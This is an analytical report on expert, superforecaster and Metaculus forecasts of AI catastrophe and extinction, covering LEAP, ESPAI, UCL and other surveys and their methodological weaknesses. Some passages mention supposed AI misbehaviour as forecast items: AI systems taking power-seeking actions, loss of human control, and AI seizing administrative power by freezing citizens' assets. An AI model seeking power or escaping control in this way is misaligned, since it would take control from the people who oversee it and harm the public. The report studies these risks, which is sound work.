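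In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes respectable short stories, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. Household robots can make coffee, but more slowly than most people. In the moderate scenario, AI completes nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days and writes novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, autonomous AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months, and robots can repair the plumbing in an unfamiliar house while doing the dishes.

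The scenarios combine software, science, art and robotics, which may not advance at the same speed. If AI surpassed every programmer by 2030 but still couldn't reliably unload a dishwasher, panelists would have to decide which scenario fits best overall.

In the summer of 2025, the institute asked panelists what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario, but they are predictions of how the panel would vote. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 20% of the panel to choose slow, should have answered 20% for slow despite believing that scenario had no chance. The institute reworded the result after readers objected.

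### AI catastrophe in Wave 9

In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. It again defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the institute, gives the expert medians for the two scenarios. The last row of the table, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' overall forecasts, which assume neither scenario.

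| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

If AI progress is rapid, the experts' median forecast rises fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. The risk by 2100 is still 2% in the slow scenario, because that scenario covers only the first few years and AI could become far more capable afterward.

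The fivefold difference can't be attributed to speed alone, because a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways that could themselves raise the risk, such as more investment or fiercer competition between countries. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore claims only to have partly identified the extra risk from rapid progress. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

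Superforecasters and members of the public also took the survey, but the text of the institute's summary gives median catastrophe forecasts only for experts. That text alone isn't enough to tell whether the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI catastrophe has closed since the XPT.

The experts also forecast catastrophe from any cause. Their overall median was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and their median for 2100 under rapid progress was 15%. The institute divided each expert's forecast for AI catastrophe by their forecast for all catastrophes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

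These shares depend partly on how panelists decide what caused a catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers serious on their own. If a government started a nuclear war after an AI system misread radar data, one panelist might call it an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear one, even if both thought the event equally likely.

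None of LEAP's first ten waves appears to include a question about extinction itself. The first three covered general progress, science, and adoption. The fourth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research and technology companies. Later waves covered robotics, the economy, geopolitics, and timelines, and Wave 9 included questions on risk. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth wave, which covered health, longevity, wealth, and happiness.

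The catastrophe forecasts put an upper limit on the probability of extinction, since the sudden death of nearly everyone would also count as a catastrophe. Applying the XPT's ratios of extinction to catastrophe forecasts (18% to 25%) to the LEAP experts' 5% would give an extinction risk of about 1%, but those ratios come from different forecasters in 2022 and can't reliably show what the LEAP panel would forecast.

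### Combining the scenarios

The 2% and 10% medians for 2100 don't determine an overall risk by themselves. That also requires a probability for each scenario and a risk for the moderate one:

P(C) = P(C | slow) × P(slow) + P(C | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(C | rapid) × P(rapid),

where *C* is an AI catastrophe by 2100. Suppose the risk under moderate progress is 4%, and treat the predicted vote shares from 2025 as probabilities, so that slow gets 28%, moderate 49% and rapid 23%. The three terms are then 0.56%, 1.96% and 2.3%, for a total of about 4.8%.

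Someone more impressed by recent progress might assign 10% to the slow scenario, 40% to moderate and 50% to rapid, and the total then rises to 6.8%. With 50% on slow, 40% on moderate and 10% on rapid, it falls to 3.6%. Two people can therefore agree on the risk in each scenario and still differ almost twofold in their overall forecasts.

Working backward from the experts' overall median of 5%, with the 2025 vote shares as weights, gives an implied risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress. The same method gives about 1.2% for 2050 and 0.1% for 2030. All three fall between the slow and rapid medians, so the experts' answers are at least roughly consistent with each other. The check is loose because it combines medians from 2026 with average predictions of a vote from 2025, and the experts may have changed their views on the scenarios in between.

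The Automated AI Risk Outlook, the live dashboard that Harford wrote about, combines forecasts from four leading language models. On September 10, 2026, their median for AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For the two later dates, this was between two and three times the experts' overall median. Forecasts also varied between models. For 2050, Claude Opus 5's was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%.

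### Smaller harms

Wave 9 also included a much less extreme event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Both superforecasters and experts thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. This implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. Panelists most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems.

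The superforecasters evidently don't think AI is harmless. Killing a tenth of humanity would take about 16 million times as many deaths as this event requires, so a group can think the smaller disaster likely and the larger one very unlikely without contradiction. Superforecasters also have more evidence about the smaller one, because they like to start from historical records, and there are long records of plane crashes, industrial accidents and power failures.

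Experts expected rapid progress to raise cybercrime losses much less than the risk of catastrophe. They forecast that losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The rapid-progress figure is about 50% higher than the slow-progress one, compared with a fivefold increase in catastrophe risk. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

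The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because both models had already been released.

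### Timelines in Wave 8

In the summer of 2025, superforecasters were still slightly more skeptical than experts about AI progress. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on 69% of the forecasts they compared, but superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on only 4%. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%.

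The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the order had reversed on two prominent timing questions by the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used METR's measure of how long a software task AI can handle, based on the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

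The other question was about AGI, which the institute defined as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. This three-year gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance to dates up to 2039 and a 25% chance to dates after 2065. In the XPT, which used a different definition of advanced AI, superforecasters had expected it 14 years later than experts did.

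The institute also repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly where the experts began. A change in membership can't explain the shift, since the same people answered both times.

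The forecasters may have revised their forecasts because AI had progressed faster than they expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Even the revised forecasts in Wave 8 soon looked too low. All three groups surveyed expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached that success rate on tasks of three hours and six minutes.

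Superforecasters are thus no longer the skeptics about how soon powerful AI will arrive. They are also more hopeful about it, with 69.8% expecting a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Their timelines don't show whether they have become more worried about extinction. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all cognitive work this century, but still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely.

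## Surveys of machine learning researchers

LEAP's organizers chose experts whom a policymaker might consult. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the familiar 5% figure, covers the wider research community. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has run the survey four times. It invites people who have recently published at a leading AI venue, whether or not they have thought about extinction.

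### From 2016 to 2023

The first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2016, 259 people answered the main question about timing. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, a random half of those eligible, because the organizers of another survey had the other half. It received 738 responses (17%). In 2023 it added four venues and found email addresses for 20,066 researchers. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question (15%).

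Almost all the questions stayed the same, so the answers can be compared over time. The main question concerns *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one forecast. The year by which such machines had a 50% chance of existing moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the first two rounds, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in all three rounds. The two results are compatible, since respondents were told to answer the risk question on the assumption that such machines will exist at some point. Adding new venues doesn't seem to have affected the comparison, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else.

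Grace and colleagues released the 2023 results as a preprint in early 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in October 2025. The same journal had published the 2016 survey.

AI Impacts appears not to have published the results of the 2024 ESPAI round. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, said they should be out soon, in reply to a forum post asking for newer surveys (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026. The newest ESPAI figures therefore date from October 2023, before most of the progress that led LEAP's panelists to revise their forecasts.

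### Four versions of the risk question

The oldest version of the question goes to every respondent. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, then divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity, ranging from an extremely good outcome in which human flourishing grows rapidly to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2022) explained that the 2022 survey added two questions that explicitly mentioned extinction because these levels of badness had come to seem ambiguous. AI Impacts added another in 2023.

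The three newer questions are about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One is about future AI advances causing this, with no date. Another is identical but adds "within the next 100 years". The third also has no date, but the cause is human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The software showed each respondent only one of the three, chosen at random.

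The medians and means in the table come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the other figures from Grace and colleagues.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
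| Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment through inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The 2022 samples were far smaller. The "extremely bad" question had 559 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. The undated question about extinction or disempowerment had 149 answers, with a median of 5%, and the question about control had 162, with a median of 10%.

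AI Impacts says the counts are low because the questions were assigned at random, in reply to some critics who concluded that most people had refused to answer. In 2023, 95% of all respondents answered whichever of the newer questions they got, and 97% answered the older one.

Limiting the period to 100 years lowered the mean by only slightly more than a tenth, so either respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

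The "extremely bad" question produced the lowest mean, though it should have produced the highest numbers. It also covered outcomes less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents could assume that very powerful machines would arrive. The format probably lowered the answers. Someone who would answer 50% to a standalone question may hesitate when those 50 points must come out of four other outcomes, some of them good. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace guessed from the similar medians that many "extremely bad" answers referred to extinction-level disasters. That may be true, but the means are much less similar than the medians.

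### Why the narrower question drew the higher median

In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimate was 10% for human extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, and 5% for human extinction caused by AI in general. No one could consistently hold both estimates, because the first event is included in the second.

Grace called the result weird and suggested an explanation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so few will answer 7%. If 49% of a group answer 10% or more and nearly everyone else answers 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred answer 10% instead, the median becomes 10%.

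In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 respondents to the broad question gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% of the 661 respondents to the narrow one. If the wording had no effect, samples of this size would still differ by four points or more about one time in ten by chance.

Still, the narrow question had the higher median in both rounds and also the higher mean in 2023, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2022. AI Impacts mentions another possibility, the *representativeness heuristic*, which is the tendency to judge an event by how well it fits a familiar picture. "Future AI advances" brings nothing in particular to mind, whereas losing control of a machine is the plot of many films. A specific story can seem more probable than the general category that contains it. Under either explanation, the 10% is no reason to think researchers consider the risk twice as high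 as the 5% suggests.

### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer to the undated question is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because very high answers raise the mean without moving the median. The 47% of respondents who answered 10% or more must have averaged about 30% to produce that mean.

Answers to the "extremely bad" question varied widely in 2022. A quarter of respondents gave that outcome a 0% chance, and nearly half gave it at least 10%. AI Impacts found that 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. These respondents contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the mean of 14%, or about a third of it.

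The median answer to this question was 5% in all three surveys, but the mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents answering 10% or more dropped from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. Because so many respondents choose 5%, the median can stay there even when many other answers change.

Some of the high answers came from optimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most respondents seem to have been unsure how AI would turn out and to have spread their probabilities widely.

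### Who answered and who didn't

Fifteen percent of the researchers who received the email took part in the survey. If those who fear AI were more likely to respond, the published median is too high.

AI Impacts tried to prevent selection bias by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It also offered $50 for the survey, which takes about 15 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. It had first offered the payment to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, and decided to pay everyone after the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. According to AI Impacts, larger invitation lists usually get lower response rates, and about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

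Few people left the survey because they objected to its questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering, most of them probably before extinction was first mentioned on the third page. AI Impacts also calculated that the median would still be 5% in the worst case, where the 5% who left early were the least worried people and another 5% who skipped the question were the next least worried.

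These checks cover only people who opened the survey, and most of the missing researchers never did. Grace and colleagues therefore looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. This seems to have distorted the results little, since academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, and the most cited researchers were about as worried as the rest. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but their median was 10%, so including more of them would have raised the figures.

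The best evidence that worried researchers did not volunteer in disproportionate numbers comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", who had discussed it a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was again 5%. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm about it.

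Activists therefore can't account for the 5% median, but a milder bias could still have raised it. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with this view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about half of all the researchers, and the true median would be about to fall below 5%. Response rates differed by more than that between industry and academia, so a true median of 2% or 3% can't be ruled out. AI Impacts also found some direct evidence that people declined because of their opinions when it asked nonrespondents for their reasons in 2024. Of the 12 who answered, two wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to present-day problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is.

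*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure from a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences AI Impacts used in 2016. About 20% of those contacted took part, 524 people, and their median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. The 2019 survey used a different definition of high-level machine intelligence and different wording for other questions, so the difference from 5% could come from the wording, the sample or the year.

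Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that it has had no trouble raising money for surveys and so has little reason to please any funder. It adds that, to reduce bias, it spent about $100,000 of the money on paying respondents.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording strongly affects their results, most clearly on timing. They asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

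A smaller change in the question also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years, while others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. Experts' risk estimates may be just as sensitive to how the question is asked.

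The risk estimates differed much less across the four versions, which AI Impacts cites as evidence that they are robust. But respondents gave a percentage in all four versions. In a survey that accompanied the XPT, college graduates gave far lower figures for extinction when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an online critique, gives the difference as a factor of 750,000, starting from a median of 5%, which would put the lower answer at about 1 in 15 million.

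AI Impacts does not think the researchers' 5% stands for a tiny probability. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% really means almost nothing, it is also hard to say what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. The group adds that AI researchers work with numbers for a living, and that nobody seems to have replicated the "1 in X" result.

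These are good replies to the claim that respondents rounded up, but they are weaker against the possibility that many had no definite probability in mind until they saw the question, and then picked a number that sounded small but respectable. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random subset of its next sample to answer in the "1 in X" format.

### Quick answers about an unspecified disaster

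AI Impacts told respondents in 2022 that the survey would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". It estimates that the median respondent in 2023 took about 16 minutes. Respondents also had to give dates for several milestones and answer other questions, so the extinction question is unlikely to have taken more than a minute or two. By comparison, LEAP's experts spend about eight minutes on each question, and the XPT's participants had months to make their forecasts.

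AI Impacts presents the answers as rough estimates rather than careful forecasts, and says that urgent, more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. It argues that the answers are still useful. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true, and even hasty answers from thousands of researchers are enough to show that it was false. AI Impacts also argues that policy rests on guesses in any case, and it would rather governments used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

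Respondents who had previously thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Some of them may have thought about it more because they were already afraid, so the difference doesn't show that reflection raises the estimate. But it is some evidence against the idea that the 5% is a careless overestimate that more thought would lower.

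(One much larger difference in the 2025 paper is probably an error. An appendix table has 71% of the people who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. But elsewhere in the appendix the first group's median for that outcome is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The table has probably swapped that entry with the one for extremely good outcomes, which would make the true figure 41%.)

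The questions also leave respondents to imagine how the disaster would happen, except for the version about control, which names a cause. It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind, which AI Impacts lists as a real weakness of the survey. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and the group says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. It warns that reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

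In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except taking actions to gain power, on which a well-known argument for extinction depends. So respondents gave a substantial probability to a terrible outcome, but the trait they doubted most was the behavior that people most often cite as its cause. They may have had other causes in mind, such as terrorists using AI to design viruses, or felt a general unease that they had never worked out in detail.

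### The University College London survey

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities, because it treats them as having special access to the future and lets survey organizers decide which dangers matter. University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers on a broader range of subjects, releasing early results in 2025 and publishing the survey in 2026. Tech Brew (2025) reported, for example, that academics were even more likely than the British public to say companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's work.

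Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their chief worry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) makes a stronger claim, but researchers who named another chief worry may also worry about existential risk.

The UCL figure of 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their chief worry, while ESPAI's 5% is a probability of extinction, so the two aren't directly comparable. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with convincing lies may well name the lies as the chief worry, because they are more likely and have already started. If every researcher answered this way, ESPAI's median would be 5% and the UCL figure would be zero.

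In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh by the share of respondents who chose "extreme". The survey also found that 54% considered the problem of machines pursuing goals that don't match human values very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

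The two surveys are consistent but in some tension. A 5% chance of human extinction is worse in expectation than almost any certain harm, so one might expect researchers who believe in it to name it as their top worry. Few do, which suggests either that researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries by expected deaths, or that many aren't very confident in the 5% figure. The second explanation is plausible because they spend little time on the question.

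The UCL survey has the weaker sample of the two, despite its size. AI Impacts notes that its response rate was 4%, that the team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and that the team doesn't seem to have reported trying to measure differences between people who answered and those who didn't. An interest in extinction specifically is unlikely to have drawn anyone to the survey, but other interests may have.

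Surveys that asked different questions give different impressions of researchers' views. Intelligibberish cites a survey by Field in which 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% of them had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. In a 2022 poll of computational linguistics researchers, described by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. On that evidence, most of them didn't consider such a catastrophe plausible, while most ESPAI respondents gave one of the worst imaginable outcomes a chance of 5% or more. However, the poll had a response rate of about 5%, and respondents may have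 taken "plausible" to mean a probability well above 5%.

Opinion may have changed since these surveys. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said a slower rate of progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said a faster one would. The questions and samples differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Support for a slowdown also can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because one researcher may consider a 1% risk far too high to continue, while another may want a slowdown mainly to protect jobs.

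## Metaculus questions on AI and extinction

Metaculus forecasters can update their forecasts from month to month as events happen, unlike the respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey. But the site's figure for AI extinction depends on very few people, and the forecasts on its various extinction questions are inconsistent with one another.

### How Metaculus calculates the community prediction

The community prediction is a weighted median, the value with half the total weight of forecasts on either side, and newer forecasts get more weight. According to Metaculus, the site keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n.

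These weights rise so steeply that, with 76 forecasts, the newest counts about 2,200 times as much as the oldest, and the newest eleven have just over half the total weight. If those eleven people all entered 2%, the community prediction would be 2% whatever the other 65 entered. Metaculus aims for a figure that responds to large shifts in opinion without following every outlier. Its rule of thumb is that a substantial change takes new forecasts from about the square root of the number of forecasters, which is about nine people on a question with 76 forecasters and about 41 on a question with 1,700.

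The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so the most influential forecast on a question that gets few new ones may be a year old. To limit this, Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, a percentage users can change in their settings, unless the user confirms or changes the forecast. The rule has little effect on questions about 2100. A forecast made when the AI extinction question opened in August 2024, and never updated, would still count until early 2032.

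An April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says users can enter probabilities only from 0.1% to 99.9%. The site bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to what happened, so a user who gave 0% to an event that then occurred would score minus infinity. Someone who thinks AI extinction is a one-in-a-million event has to enter at least 0.1%, a thousand times their estimate. This hardly affects a median of 2%, because forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% both fall below the median and lower it equally. It would matter if most users thought the risk was under 0.1%, as the best-scoring fifth of XPT superforecasters did.

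### A question from the conditional trees project

The Metaculus question that matches the XPT's definition of extinction, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, is tagged "Conditional Trees: AI Risk". The tag refers to a Forecasting Research Institute project that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. The user lbiii opened the question on August 11, 2024, the day before the institute released the report.

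The project aimed to find events in the next few decades that would change people's estimates of AI extinction. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability for the "ultimate question", AI extinction by 2100, then named events that would shift this probability substantially and that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events met these criteria only if another event happened first, so the answers form a branching tree.

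The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with checkable outcomes. Eight superforecasters (one of them without the official title) estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to change their mind after learning the answer.

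Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI extinction at 1%. A warning event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that forecast to 5.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would move the forecast by 0.9 percentage points on average. A far more alarming event that would raise the forecast to 50%, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, would move it by about 0.1 points on average. By this simple measure, a question about the first event is roughly nine times as informative.

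McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two prediction platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond well, reached 6.34% of the maximum possible value. Another, at 3.55%, covered AI systems taking over administrative power by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether efforts to align superhuman AI would succeed, reached 0.28%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platforms'. The difference for later dates was similar but not statistically significant.

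There were only eight raters, all relatively skeptical about AI risk, so the result shows what a few skeptics would find informative. It still suggests that a popular AI question on a forecasting site can be nearly useless as evidence about extinction. This isn't really the sites' fault, since their users choose questions that interest them. But the questions designed to be informative have few forecasters. One on Metaculus, apparently the counterpart of the highest-scoring question, is about whether the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Its forecast was 80% in October 2025, with 34 forecasters.

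The project's report defines the ultimate question as whether the world population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, "with AI being a proximate cause of such reduction". The phrase "a proximate cause" allows for other causes as well. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed nearly everyone, the result could count as AI extinction even though the system did exactly what its users wanted.

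The 21 experts gave this outcome a mean probability of 17%. This isn't a replacement for the XPT experts' 3%, because that figure is a median and because McCaslin and colleagues describe the 21 experts as highly concerned about AI.

### The older questions

The Metaculus question on human extinction with by far the most forecasters is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers extinction from any cause. Extinction here means that nobody is left. Under an earlier title, the question was whether there would be zero living humans on Earth on January 1, 2100.

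Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) divides a disaster into steps. The first is *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), which requires the fall to happen within a five-year period. The second is whether an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The third, from 2019, is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more.

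The series defines a catastrophe slightly differently from this report. Its 10% fall in population is a net change, so births during the five years offset deaths, whereas the XPT counted only deaths. The term "failure-mode" also seems to exclude the case of the terrorists using an obedient AI system.

| Question | Opened | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 | August 2024 | 1.0% (44 forecasters), January 2025 | 2% (76), October 2025 |
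| Humans go extinct before 2100, any cause | November 2017 | 2%, March 2024 | 1% (about 1,700), November 2025 |
| Population falls at least 10% in five years by 2100, any cause | October 2018 | 30%, October 2024 | 35% (413), November 2025 |
| AI is the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | October 2018 | 37%, October 2024 | 25% (468), June 2026 |
| Population falls at least 95%, if an AI catastrophe occurs | January 2019 | 68% (226), October 2024 | 22%, August 2025 |

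The 2% figure for extinction from any cause comes from notes by the pseudonymous Arepo. The 25% figure for AI as the cause comes from the *Ragnarök Question Series* as of June 2026, down from 27% in October 2025.

Multiplying the forecasts in the series gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, which no single question covers. With a 35% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 27% chance that AI would be the cause, the probability of an AI catastrophe by then is about 9.5%. With a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, the probability of AI causing that many deaths by 2100 is about 2.1%.

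This figure from the Ragnarök series is almost the same as the direct question's 2% for AI extinction, but the October 2024 readings give about 7.5%. The Ragnarök figure therefore fell by almost three-quarters in roughly a year, while the direct question rose from 1.0% in January 2025 to 2% in October. Someone following only the Ragnarök series would have concluded that Metaculus users were becoming much less worried about AI, and someone following only the direct question would have concluded the opposite.

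Most of the fall came from the last step, Tamay's question on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. The forecast dropped from 68% around October 2024 to 45% in December, while the number of forecasters rose only from 226 to 241. Under Metaculus' rule of thumb, those 15 newcomers could have moved the figure by themselves, since 15 is about the square root of 226, although existing users may also have revised their forecasts. The middle half of the December forecasts ran from 13% to 86%, and when forecasts are spread that widely, a few new ones can move the median a long way.

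### Why AI alone came out above all causes together

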